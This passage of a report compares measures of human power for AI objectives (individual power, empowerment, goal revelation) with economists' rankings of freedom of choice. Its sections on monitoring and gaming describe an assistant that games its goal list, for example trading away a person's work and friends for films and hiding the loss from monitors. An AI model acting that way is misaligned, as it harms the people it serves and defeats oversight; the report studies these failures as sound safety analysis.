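This is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, discounted by γₕ for each step of delay. The expectation over the next state, s′, comes from a model of how the person would act when pursuing g. The model can include mistakes, habits and false beliefs about other people, whereas standard POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally.

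Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals in the family:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in\mathcal G_h} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent ζ, which must be greater than 1, gives reliable success extra weight. If a person can attain any of k goals for certain and without delay, and no others, their power is log₂ k whatever the value of ζ. With the five outcomes of the two rooms as the goals, and ignoring the discount for one step, Room L therefore scores 1 bit and Room R about 1.58 bits, the same as their empowerment.

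Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms. Four of them together make individual power depend on a sum with one term per goal:

- Neutrality: only the capabilities matter, and not which goals they belong to.
- Raising any capability raises power, without sudden jumps.
- Independence: a goal that is equally attainable in two states has no effect on which state ranks higher.
- Adding an unattainable goal to the family changes nothing.

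A fifth axiom requires power to increase when a more attainable goal gains some probability of being attained and a less attainable one loses the same amount. Each term must therefore grow faster than the capability. A sixth axiom requires the ranking to stay the same when every capability is discounted by the same factor. Only positive powers, negative powers and logarithms satisfy this axiom. Negative powers and logarithms are undefined for a capability of 0, so each term must be a positive power, and the fifth axiom requires its exponent to be above 1.

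The logarithm comes from a seventh axiom, which requires power to add up across unrelated decisions. Someone who can choose between two jobs and, separately, among three flats can attain six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 3.

The axioms for capability leave more choices open. They allow a range of increasing functions to be applied to the probabilities before averaging and to the average afterwards, and Heitzig and Potham say that they chose the simplest option for pragmatic reasons. No axiom fixes the exponent, the discount or the contents of the family.

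### What belongs on the list

The 2026 paper places one condition on the goal family, called coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The person has therefore always attained some goal already, and individual power can't fall below 0. Heitzig and Potham call this a very weak form of goal-agnosticism, and two families that satisfy it can rank Room L and Room R in opposite orders. If the goals are "there is a clinic" and "there is no clinic", every state belongs to one of them. Someone in Room L has attained the second and can attain the first, which gives 1 bit, while someone in Room R can never have a clinic and gets 0. If the goals are instead a crimson wall, a scarlet wall, a ruby wall and none of these, coverage still holds, but Room R gets 2 bits and Room L gets 0.

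Heitzig and Potham describe their approach as "completely goal-agnostic" and want to find out whether such an approach is enough to make an AI system both safe and useful. It is goal-agnostic in the sense that the system forms no belief about which goal a person has, but it still needs a list of possible goals. They suggest deriving the list from what large language models have learned about the things people generally want, which avoids collecting data on individuals. That seems a sensible source, but the list would then contain the goals people write about, in whatever detail they describe them.

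A similar qualification applies to the statement by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues that individual power "carries no prior". If the family has N goals, the formula is equivalent to

$$I_h(s)=\log_2 N+\log_2\left(\frac1N\sum_{g\in\mathcal G_h} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}\right).$$

The first term is the same in every state, so the ranking comes entirely from an average in which each goal has weight 1/N. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues themselves describe these weights as a uniform prior over goals. They mean that the robot has no opinion about the person's actual goal. That is true, but equal weights give the same ranking of states whether or not anyone believes in them. Heitzig and Potham also mention replacing the plain sum with an expected value under a prior that the system updates as it learns about the person. If that prior gives every goal equal weight, the ranking is the same as with the plain sum.

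Because the goals have equal weights, the score depends on how finely the list divides them, much as POWER and empowerment depend on whether near-duplicate outcomes are merged. If a person can attain ten goals for certain and someone splits one of them into eleven slightly different versions, the sum goes from 10 to 20 and the person's score rises by 1 bit, as much as it would with ten new opportunities.

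One can even do this without changing the states, because goals are sets of states that can overlap. Adding the goal "a public building", which a clinic or a school would satisfy, gives the person in Room L a third attainable goal, so Room L ties with Room R.

Splitting goals can also change whom the system helps. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that favours those who have least:

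$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The paper states explicitly that ξ expresses an aversion to inequality. At ξ = 1, for example, no gain to one other person can make up for reducing someone's power from 1 bit to 0.

The assistant could either increase one person's attainable goals from one to two or another's from four to eight. At ξ = 1, helping the first person reduces the sum in the formula to 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, while helping the second reduces it only to 1 + 1/8 = 1.125. A smaller sum means more aggregate power, so the assistant helps the first person.

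But suppose the list has sixteen near-identical versions of each of the first person's goals. Helping the first person then gives 1/32 + 1/4, or about 0.28, and helping the second gives 1/16 + 1/8, or about 0.19. The assistant now helps the second person, who already had more, because the list describes the first person's goals in greater detail.

An appendix to the 2026 paper acknowledges that such differences could distort the measure or allow someone to manipulate it. As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham consider making every state in the world model a goal, so that nobody has to choose a separate list. If the world branches like a tree and no two paths ever rejoin, individual power then follows from a recursion:

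$$2^{I_h(s)}=1+\gamma_h^{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s)^{\zeta}\,2^{I_h(s')}.$$

Here Pr(s′ | s) is the chance of reaching s′ next if the person is aiming for it. With γₕ close to 1, Room L counts as about three goals (the room itself and two buildings) and Room R as four. If the model also includes two stages of construction before each building is finished, Room L counts as about seven, because each stage of the clinic or school is also a goal. Room L then has about 2.81 bits and Room R has 2, although the people have the same choices as before.

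Heitzig and Potham had rejected a similar option in their 2025 paper, using single final states as goals, partly because it would behave badly whenever someone refined the world model. The appendix removes the list of goals, but the choices made by whoever builds the model then have the effects that the list had.

The choice of a family of goals matters less when a change helps with nearly every goal in it. In the 2025 paper, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person whose way was blocked by a locked door. The robot did not know which square the person wanted to reach, and it counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test shows that the method can produce useful help without guessing the person's goal. Because the family included that goal, the test does not show what happens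 when it is left out.

### How much reliability should count

The 2025 paper explains the exponent ζ with an example in which a person chooses between two coin tosses, each deciding between two different goals. The person can attain any one of the four goals with probability 1/2. At ζ = 1, this choice scores 4 × 1/2 = 2, the same as a choice between two certain results. Heitzig and Potham consider the person with certain results more powerful, and an exponent above 1 gives that person a higher score.

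The size of the exponent can matter as much as whether it is above 1. In the earlier counterexample, cubing the chances of success ranked state Y, where one of the two outcomes was certain, above state X, where neither was. With an exponent of 2 and no discount, X ranks higher, by 1.28 to 1.25 before taking logarithms. The order changes at an exponent of about 2.25, and the axioms allow any exponent above 1.

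Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly because of a symmetry. Suppose the goals divide the possible outcomes into k groups. A person who can choose any group has log₂ k bits. If chance decides, with each group equally likely whatever the person does, the score is

$$\log_2\left(k\cdot k^{-\zeta}\right)=(1-\zeta)\log_2 k,$$

which is −log₂ k at ζ = 2. They interpret the first case as an all-powerful person facing powerless nature and the second as the reverse, so they find it natural for the scores to be equally far from 0. They add that an exponent of 2 leads to simpler formulas.

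This is a fairly weak reason for deciding how much certainty is worth. It also conflicts with coverage, because a negative score is possible only if the person's current state belongs to no goal. The 2025 paper required only that every complete trajectory satisfy some goal, which allows negative scores. We can apply the 2026 condition by making the starting state a goal of its own. With four groups, ζ = 2 and again no discount, the score is then about 2.32 bits when the person chooses and 0.32 bits when chance does, so the two scores are no longer symmetric.

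The exponent would also affect how many options an AI system offers. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu. If the person is e^β times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item, individual power is highest when the menu has about

$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

items. At β = 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the right item as any one wrong item. A system that uses an exponent of 2 would then offer 19 options, and the person would get the one they wanted about 53 per cent of the time. At an exponent of 3 it would offer about 10, and the person would succeed about 69 per cent of the time. Empowerment would favour ever longer menus, because it ignores mistakes.

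### Between individual power and empowerment

Heitzig and Potham compare their measure with empowerment in Proposition 3, which covers a single decision by a fully rational person. If each final outcome is a goal and ζ = 1, individual power is at least as high as empowerment. For larger exponents, it is at least as high as a version of empowerment that subtracts a penalty for unpredictable results:

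$$\max_{\pi}\left[I(A;S')-(\zeta-1)\,H(S'\mid A)\right].$$

The result does not apply to the full measure. An exponent of 1 violates the reliability axiom, and according to a footnote, the goals in the proposition violate coverage. The inequality can also fail if the person makes mistakes. Someone who picks at random in Room L, regardless of their goal, attains each building with probability 1/2. Their individual power at ζ = 1 is log₂ 1 = 0, but their empowerment is still 1 bit.

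Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find a closer connection by adding a third quantity, goal revelation. They imagine an observer who does not know the person's goal, G, and watches the resulting trajectory, ξ. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the two, or how much the observer learns about the goal on average. Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s)\;\le\; I(G;\xi\mid s)\;\le\; I(A\to\xi\mid s)\;\le\;\mathfrak E(s).$$

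The rightmost term is empowerment, in the version that covers whole trajectories and lets people respond to events. It is the largest directed information that any behaviour could produce, so it can't be less than what the person's actual behaviour produces. That amount can't be less than goal revelation, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

The left-hand term, B, is a floor computed from individual power. If people usually attain the goals they pursue, an observer can guess someone's goal by checking which one came about. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how uncertain an observer who usually guesses right can be. For N goals and individual power of at least 0, the floor is

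$$B(s)=\log_2 N-h_2(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{I_h(s)}}{N},$$

where h₂(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The floor rises with individual power and reaches the maximum, log₂ N, when every goal is certain. It requires equally likely goals that never overlap. It also requires that the person has not attained any goal at the start, which is the opposite of coverage.

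The quantities can rank situations differently even though the inequalities hold. The following values for states X and Y are calculated from the definitions, with ζ = 1 and no discount.

| Quantity, in bits | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Individual power | 0.678 | 0.585 |
| Floor B | 0.278 | 0.189 |
| Goal revelation | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| Empowerment | 0.278 | 0.322 |

X ranks first on individual power and the floor, while Y ranks first on goal revelation and empowerment. When outcome b occurs in Y, the observer can be sure the person wanted it, even though a person who wants b gets it only half the time.

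### Switches and crossed wires

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a toggle board to show how much empowerment can differ from the ability to attain goals. A person stands in a hub connected to four rooms, and each of the four goals is to enter one of them. There is also a board with seven switches. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches will work, and the person has three steps.

If the switches work, at each step the person can flip one of the seven or wait. This gives 8³ = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot enter any room. If the doors work, the person can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits. Every goal is then attainable with certainty, and goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block the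 doors. Adding switches or steps could make its preference for the board arbitrarily large.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an assistant to maximise empowerment, because real environments are full of details that people can affect but don't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of dust: people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle lies.

But the switches are worthless here only because no goal on the list involves them. If every pattern of switches were added as a goal, a person with a working board could produce 64 patterns within three steps, giving an individual power of 6 bits. With working doors, they could enter any of four rooms or keep the present pattern, giving about 2.32 bits. Individual power would then be higher with the board, too. The measure avoids this mistake in the original example because someone has already judged that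 rooms matter and switches don't.

Goal revelation can fail even if everything the person affects is relevant. For example, a lift might have two buttons, each of which takes passengers to the intended floor 90 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the lift gets stuck in the same place. If someone swaps the wires, passengers who want the first floor go to the second, and vice versa.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Capability for each goal | Floor B |
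|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
| Scrambled | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knows about the wiring can infer passengers' intended destinations equally well in both cases, so an assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to prefer the working lift.

The capabilities are 0 only if passengers keep pressing the same buttons. Real passengers would probably notice after a trip or two and press the other one, which would return their capability to 0.9. With a thousand scrambled controls, they might never work it out. Individual power can reflect this difference only if the model of human behaviour includes how people learn, so the measure depends on that model as well as on the list of goals.

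### Agreement in random environments

The simulation of 50,000 states that gave the rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and the floor also compared which state ranked first on each quantity in each environment.

| Pair of quantities | Same best state | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 57.8% | 0.751 |
| Goal revelation and the floor B | 41.8% | 0.619 |

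This agreement is stronger than it sounds when Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe it as close to a coin flip, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2 per cent of the time. Near misses were also common, and on average the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96 per cent of the states in its environment.

Treating every outcome as a goal favours agreement because it rules out useless switches. Nothing is scrambled either, since each goal is the outcome of the same name, and the simulated people always choose the best action for their goal. Even so, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation used an exponent of 1, so it did not test the reliability preference that Heitzig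 and Potham's axioms require.

These results come from a November 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude models to draft the text, derive the mathematics and write the code, while one author directed the work and revised the prose. They used fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for errors, and they take full responsibility for the paper. Readers can check the toggle board and the scrambled interface by hand. The proof of the chain is short and relies on established inequalities. The simulation is harder to check without running the code, which the paper links to.

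### Monitoring and gaming

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor the people who use a real system. It needs two statistics from records of their interactions. One is p, the share of interactions in which people get what they were pursuing. The other is K, the average number of listed goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not. If the N goals are equally likely, goal revelation is at least

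$$p\log_2\frac{p}{K/N}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-K/N}.$$

With four goals, a success rate of 90 per cent and K = 1, this floor is about 1.37 bits. If the success rate stays the same but a typical interaction satisfies three of the four goals, the floor falls to about 0.10 bits, because people would often have succeeded whichever goal they were pursuing.

The number can't be used on its own, because the formula gives about 0.42 bits even if nobody ever gets what they want and K is still 1. A monitor therefore also has to check that p is higher than K/N. Estimating p also requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing, which individual power was designed not to require. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the estimate depends on the goal family, and they advise against training a system on the estimate because that would corrupt the measurement.

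A system that maximises individual power could cause a worse problem if it has any influence over the list of goals. Suppose a person can attain only 16 goals on the list, all involving work and friends. An assistant's actions make all 16 unattainable, and the list gains 64 films that the person can watch at home. Measured power rises from 4 bits to 6. Deleting the lost goals from the list would not change the score, because unattainable goals contribute nothing, but it would make the loss harder for readers of the list to notice.

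Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets, and they ask independent researchers to look for such failures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that a robot maximising this kind of objective can game its choice of goal family. They announce a companion manuscript on the problem and a possible fix, but the manuscript does not appear to be public yet.

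## Whether any measure of power can be free of values

Heitzig and Potham's declared list makes the values in a measure easier to find, but it leaves open whether some other measure could do without them. The argument that none can has four premises:

1. A measure that ranks every pair of situations must sometimes compare two that each offer something the other lacks.
2. That comparison requires either weights for the options or a rule that treats them alike.
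3. A rule that treats options alike gives an answer only once someone has described the options.
4. Choosing the description requires a judgement about what matters.

If all four hold, any measure that ranks every pair builds in values. Economists and political philosophers have debated much the same question since the late 1970s, while trying to measure a person's freedom of choice, which is close to power. Amartya Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, recalls that the economist Frank Knight refused to call being too poor to buy something a lack of freedom, and called it "a deprivation of power" instead.

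### Ranking only by containment

One way to avoid choosing a reward distribution is to leave some pairs of situations unranked, and to count one situation as giving more power than another only if it offers everything the other does and more. A room that offers everything another does never has less POWER, whatever the distribution. When outcomes are certain and permanent, a room that never has less POWER than another must also offer everything the other does, because if it lacked the other's clinic, an indicator reward for the clinic would give it less POWER. Containment then gives exactly the comparisons on which all reward distributions agree.

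The idea extends to actions that can fail. In state X of the earlier counterexample, a person who can choose between actions at random can give outcome a any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. In state Y the range is 0.5 to 1. Neither range contains the other, so containment does not rank the two states. A state with a free choice between a and b has the full range from 0 to 1, so it ranks above both. Empowerment never contradicts such a ranking, because adding actions cannot reduce a channel's capacity and adding mixtures of existing actions cannot increase it.

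The drawback of containment is that it ranks few pairs. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, a review of ways to rank sets of options, Foster (2010) describes the ranking as severely incomplete. Five outcomes give 31 possible menus (the economists' term for sets of available options) and 465 pairs of menus. Containment ranks 180 of those pairs, or about 39 per cent. With ten outcomes it ranks 11 per cent, and with twenty only 0.6 per cent. It does not rank Room L against Room R.

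Rankings by containment hold up fairly well when the description of outcomes changes. If one menu contains another, it still does after some of the outcomes are merged, so merging can turn a ranking into a tie but cannot reverse it. Splitting outcomes can destroy a ranking, though. If door colour counts as part of the outcome, and one town can have a clinic with a green door while another can have a clinic with a blue door, neither menu contains the other. For the student whose blog records everything, writing different entries leads to menus with no outcomes in common.

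Containment may still be useful for noticing that people are losing power. Someone who loses the right to appeal against a decision and gains nothing in return has no more power than before under any distribution of goals, and less under any that gives some weight to appealing. But few real changes are so simple. If an assistant takes away sixteen things a person could do and adds one trivial option, such as a new shade of wallpaper, containment no longer ranks the two situations. Anyone could therefore hide a loss from a monitor based on containment by adding a trivial option.

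Foster also describes a compromise for a person with several possible preference orderings. One menu offers at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of those orderings. When the list includes all possible orderings, this is the same as containment. When it includes only one, only each menu's best option matters. If every ordering on the list puts a clinic or a school above all the shades, Room L ranks above Room R. Adding the ordering of a fresco restorer who puts crimson first leaves the rooms unranked again. The compromise can rank more pairs than containment only if someone decides which orderings to leave off the list.

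### Three axioms that lead to counting

Anyone who does want a complete ranking could try to treat the options alike. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked what this would involve and found that three plausible axioms leave only one possibility, which is to count the options. As Foster restates them, the axioms are:

- Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
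- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, does not change how they rank.

The two rooms show how the proof works. By the axiom about single options, a menu with only the clinic ties with a menu with only crimson. Adding the school to both preserves the tie, so {clinic, school} ties with {crimson, school}. The school alone also ties with scarlet alone, so adding crimson to both shows that {crimson, school} ties with {crimson, scarlet}. Room L therefore offers as much freedom as a choice between two shades. Since {scarlet, ruby} offers more than {scarlet}, adding crimson to both shows that all three shades offer more than two, so Room R ranks above Room L. Repeating these steps shows that any two menus of the same size tie and that a larger menu always ranks above a smaller one.

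Foster tests how much each axiom contributes by weakening it. If the only requirement is that adding a second option doesn't reduce freedom, the only new ranking allowed is the trivial one, in which all menus tie. If the third axiom covers adding options but not removing them, the possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. The rooms tie if the limit is two, and Room R wins if it is three or more. None of these rankings puts Room L first. Foster concludes that the key axiom is the one that makes all single options equal, because it ensures that every remaining ranking is a form of counting. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, under which it makes no difference which goals a person's capabilities belong to, has a similar role in their measure.

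Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive" principle. They point out that a choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red car, although both offer two options.

Sen later raised a different objection. A person choosing among three options they find dreadful seems to have less freedom than one choosing among three they find excellent, yet counting gives both menus the same score. Empowerment also doesn't depend on how good the options are, so a prisoner who can choose among three equally miserable cells has log₂ 3 bits. A defender of counting could reply that the prisoner has a real choice and that the misery is a separate complaint. This reply is harder to accept because it implies that a fourth miserable cell would give the prisoner more power.

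One remedy, dating from a 1982 proposal by Peter Jones and Robert Sugden, is to count only the options that a reasonable person might choose. The miserable cells might then count for nothing. In the two rooms, Room R still leads by three to two if a reasonable person might choose any of the shades, but Room L leads by two to one if crimson is the only reasonable shade. The remedy in effect gives each option a weight of 1 or 0, and someone has to decide which options are reasonable. That decision can matter a great deal to people with unusual convictions. If no reasonable person is thought to refuse a blood transfusion, then by this measure a law that forbids refusal takes no freedom from a Jehovah's Witness.

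### Adding up possible tastes

One can weight options by how much people might want them, instead of treating them alike. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps studies a person who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If the person knew what they would want, two menus combined would never be worth more to them than the better of the two. Kreps allows for people who strictly prefer the combined menu to either menu alone, as someone might if they don't yet know whether their town will need a clinic or a school.

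He assumed that the person can rank all menus consistently and never considers a menu worse for having more on it. He also assumed that if adding some options to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown. For a finite set of options, he proved that any such ranking has the form

$$v(A)=\sum_{s}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s).$$

Each s is a possible future taste, and U(x, s) is how good option x is under that taste. The person ranks menus as if they took the value of the best option on each menu under every taste and added up those values.

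This is good evidence for the premise that a complete ranking requires weights or a symmetry. Someone who ranks every menu and meets Kreps's conditions ranks them as though they had assigned utilities to a list of tastes, even if they have never thought about tastes. Ranking menus by how many options they contain also fits the formula, with one taste for each option and the same utility for getting it. But the theorem covers only menus where choosing an option guarantees getting it. It therefore does not conflict with the earlier finding that no reward distribution reproduces empowerment's ranking of X, Y and Y′, because actions can fail there.

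Kreps's formula has no separate term for probabilities. If someone adds them, the ranking is not enough to determine them, because a taste's probability and the size of its utilities act as a single weight, as they do for goals in POWER. Suppose a person's ranking of menus fits values of 6 for Room L and 4 for Room R. They may expect to want a building with probability 0.6 and a shade with probability 0.4, and care equally in either case. Or they may expect to want a building with probability 0.2 and a shade with probability 0.8, but care six times as much when they want a building. Both descriptions give the same ratio of three to two between the rooms.

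Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, confirms that standard versions of Kreps's model cannot separate tastes from beliefs. He separates them by letting the ranking of menus depend on observable circumstances. *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) instead uses data on what people later choose. These data identify both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities if people correctly anticipate their own choices. In the example, if the person picks a building only a fifth of the time when everything is available, the second description is correct.

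With enough data of this kind, a designer could take the weights from the person whose power is being measured. This would replace the designer's values with the person's own, which is not always an improvement. Sen gives the example of a disabled person who comes to terms with being unable to move about and takes pleasure in small mercies. Measures based on happiness or desire do not reflect the deprivation. A prisoner who had stopped wanting to leave might rank an unlocked cell no higher than a locked one, and a measure built from that ranking would show no loss of power when a guard locked the cell.

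Kreps's formula closely resembles POWER, with possible tastes in place of reward functions. The correspondence in the table is this report's own, based on the definitions for outcomes that are certain and permanent. The economists did not propose it.

| Way of ranking menus | Corresponding measure of power | What the ranking depends on, given the list of options |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | POWER at least as high under every reward distribution | Nothing further |
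| Counting, as in Pattanaik and Xu | Empowerment | Equal treatment of the options |
| Best option under one preference | Optimal value under one reward function | One goal |
| Sum over possible tastes, as in Kreps | POWER | The reward distribution, including the scale of rewards |

Foster describes an extension by Kenneth Arrow that is even closer to POWER, because it assigns probabilities to a person's possible utility functions and combines the best utility that a menu offers under each. If all preference orderings are possible and equally likely, Arrow's ranking can reduce to counting the options on each menu. POWER also ranks these menus by their number of outcomes when the reward distribution is IID.

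Kreps and POWER differ mainly in where the weights come from. Kreps starts with a ranking that a person already has and derives weights that fit it, whereas someone who uses POWER chooses the weights and gets a ranking from them. Observing people can therefore correct a mistake about their tastes in Kreps's model, but it cannot correct a choice of reward distribution that was never supposed to describe anyone's tastes.

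### Variety in place of number

Counting ranked Room R first because the list treated three shades as separate options. Subdividing options in this way also causes problems for the principle of indifference. Perhaps taking account of how similar the options are could fix the counting rule without anyone having to judge which options are better.

In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett (2015) sets out the case for this approach before defending a role for counting. He quotes the philosopher Lawrence Crocker, who thought that a person who can be a pitcher or a poet is freer than one who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another position in baseball. The usual reasons for neutrality seem to support variety as well. One is that people can be wrong about what is valuable. If someone is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel but is mistaken, having a train as the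 other option protects them better than having a red car. Garnett also imagines a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but prints its licences in many fonts and layouts. Couples there have many options but very little variety, and the state does not allow for different ways of life.

POWER can represent this if similar options share rewards, as the shades of red could. Doing so doesn't require anyone to judge whether trains are better than cars.

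A measure of variety still requires someone to decide how similar two options are, using features that matter to somebody. A clinic and a school might have identical floor plans but provide very different services. Crimson and ruby are close in wavelength, but for the restorer, choosing one over the other may decide whether the work succeeds. Measuring variety instead of counting options therefore moves the judgement from listing the options to comparing them. This may well be an improvement, because people with different goals can often agree that two shades of red are more alike than a clinic and a school.

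### Measuring freedom by physical extent

The political philosopher Ian Carter rejects the premise that describing the options requires a judgement about what matters. He holds that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that it is worth having apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do. A measure that weighted each freedom by its importance could not capture this value, because it would mostly repeat what people already thought about those things. Carter therefore measures freedom by physical extent. Roughly, he asks how much of the possible movement of bodies and objects through space and time is open to a person, counting combinations of actions the person could perform together.

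Carter (2022), in *Freedom Without Trimmings*, again defends a non-evaluative conception of freedom, this time against Matthew Kramer. Kramer accepts that people make mistakes about which freedoms are important. He replies, in a passage Garnett quotes, that their judgements are very often correct, and that the risk of error is no reason to avoid making them altogether.

A ranking by physical extent would probably put Room L far above Room R, because putting up a building moves thousands of tonnes of material and painting a wall moves a few litres of paint. Many people would welcome that ranking, but it isn't based on health or education. If Room R offered three places to dump a hill of gravel instead of three shades of paint, it could easily rank first.

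The same problem affects the freedoms that people care about most. Refusing a marriage proposal, casting a vote or signing a contract involves very little movement, while pushing boulders around a field involves a lot. Carter's defenders could answer that small acts make larger ones possible, since a signature can start the construction of a clinic. But the extent of the signature then depends on how far one follows its effects, much as empowerment depends on the horizon. One must also choose among several physical magnitudes. A crane that can lift ten tonnes by one metre moves more mass than a van that can carry one tonne for a kilometre, but the van moves its load a thousand times as far.

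Even so, Carter's approach exposes a weakness in the argument. Once someone has fixed the magnitude, measuring it takes no judgement about which outcomes are good. Ranking buildings by their number of exits, or people by the length of their names, is complete and free of values in this sense. The judgement comes in when someone claims that the resulting number measures power, in a sense that would make losing power worrying. The premise should therefore be that choosing a description which makes the result a good measure of power requires a judgement about what matters. The revised argument is hard to resist, but it shows only that the reasons for preferring a complete measure to its rivals depend on values, even though its calculations can be free of them.

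Sen makes a similar point in saying that the crucial question about freedom of choice is "Choice of what?" Economists had traditionally answered with bundles of goods. But if two people own identical bicycles and only one can ride, they differ in their ability to get about despite having the same choice of goods. How the question is answered can also reverse a ranking of countries. In 1984, South Africa was well ahead of China in the goods an average income could buy, with a gross national product of 2,340 dollars per head against 310, but well behind in the chance to live a long life, with a life expectancy of 54 years against 69.

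Sen prefers capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do or be, such as being well nourished. He accepts that combining them requires weights and that choosing the weights is "inescapably evaluational". This does not make the choice arbitrary. Goods are mostly a means to something else, and people differ in what they can do with them. That is a good reason to prefer capabilities, even though it depends on a judgment about what matters.

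### Explicit weights and fixed parameters

A complete measure of power will reflect someone's judgement about what matters, so designers have to decide how to include that judgement. They can write it down as a reward distribution or a list of goals, or they can use a measure such as empowerment, whose results depend on structural parameters like the horizon, the sensor and the noise.

Explicit weights have the advantage that anyone affected by them can easily understand and dispute them, as with a clinic that counts for 0.3 and ruby paint that counts for 0.13. They are also easy to abuse. With indicator rewards, Room L ranks first whenever the clinic and the school together have more than half the weight, so a contractor who hoped to build them would only need to raise their combined weight from 0.49 to 0.51. Such a small change would be hard to challenge, because nobody has evidence about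 the right weights to two decimal places. Publishing scores of 0.51 and 0.49 would also make the measure look more precise than it is.

Reporting the break-even point would avoid some of this. Supporters of either room can accept that Room L gives more power if buildings deserve more than half the weight, and they can then see exactly what they disagree about. With many goals there would be no single break-even point, but a designer could still report how much the weights would have to change to alter the ranking.

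Structural parameters are harder to adjust in favour of one result than a reward distribution, which can give more weight to a single goal and leave the others nearly unchanged. A longer horizon affects every option of every person in the model, so lengthening it to help one comparison would probably change many others. Some structural parameters, such as the resolution of a robot's camera, are facts that nobody needs to choose.

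But people can still search among parameters. Five horizons, four sensors and three noise levels give 60 versions of empowerment, and a company could calculate them all and publish the most convenient result. Requiring the company to choose the parameters before seeing any results would help, and the same rule would work for reward distributions.

The more serious problem is that the effects of parameters are hard to see. A horizon of three steps may exclude every effect on a person's pension as completely as a weight of zero would, yet it looks like a technical detail when listed in a table. A pensioner who would quickly object to the zero weight might never notice that the horizon does the same thing. The engineer who chose the horizon to save computing time may not have noticed either.

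This may not matter much for a robot whose body and task largely determine the parameters. But when a measure covers human power, the people concerned have a claim to know what is being counted on their behalf. Explicit weights seem better for such measures despite the risk of manipulation, because people can at least catch someone manipulating a number they can see.

### Whether a few values are enough

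Rohin Shah argues that an impact measure can hardly be safe, useful and independent of values, but this leaves room for measures that depend on values only slightly. Aiming for such a measure would be reasonable, but the number of choices in a measure is a poor guide to how much they affect the result. In Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, one axiom makes all single options equal, and together with the other two it requires every pair of menus to be ranked by counting their options. A measure with fifty carefully chosen weights might depend less on any one judgement than counting depends on that axiom.

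It seems more useful to ask in which disagreements a measure favors one side. Garnett describes a moderate neutrality, in which a political state stays neutral on a substantial range of disputes but not necessarily all of them. The weight it gives a particular freedom then depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are in that case, which people can debate. By this standard, a measure that treats clean water and water containing lead as different outcomes is unobjectionable, because hardly anybody would defend treating them as the same. A measure in which enough holiday destinations outweigh having a child is much less neutral, even if its only assumption is that all states of the world count equally.

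The amount of agreement needed also depends on how the measure is used. When people use it only to compare situations, small errors in the weights change the order of situations that were already close. But an AI system that maximises the measure will look for the situations where the errors are largest. Weights that are good enough to compare two towns may therefore be dangerous as an objective, as with the person who lost sixteen goals involving work and friends and gained sixty-four films.

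Monitoring can avoid some of the weighting. Foster notes that a list of numbers can represent an incomplete ranking, in which one situation ranks above another only if none of its numbers is lower and at least one is higher. A monitor could publish such a list for each group of people, with each entry showing how attainable one declared goal is. Someone would still have to choose the goals but would not have to decide their relative importance, and a trivial new option could not hide a loss elsewhere on the list. In the case of the films, the monitor would report sixteen losses and sixty-four gains, and the person who had lost the work and the friends could say whether the films made up for those losses.
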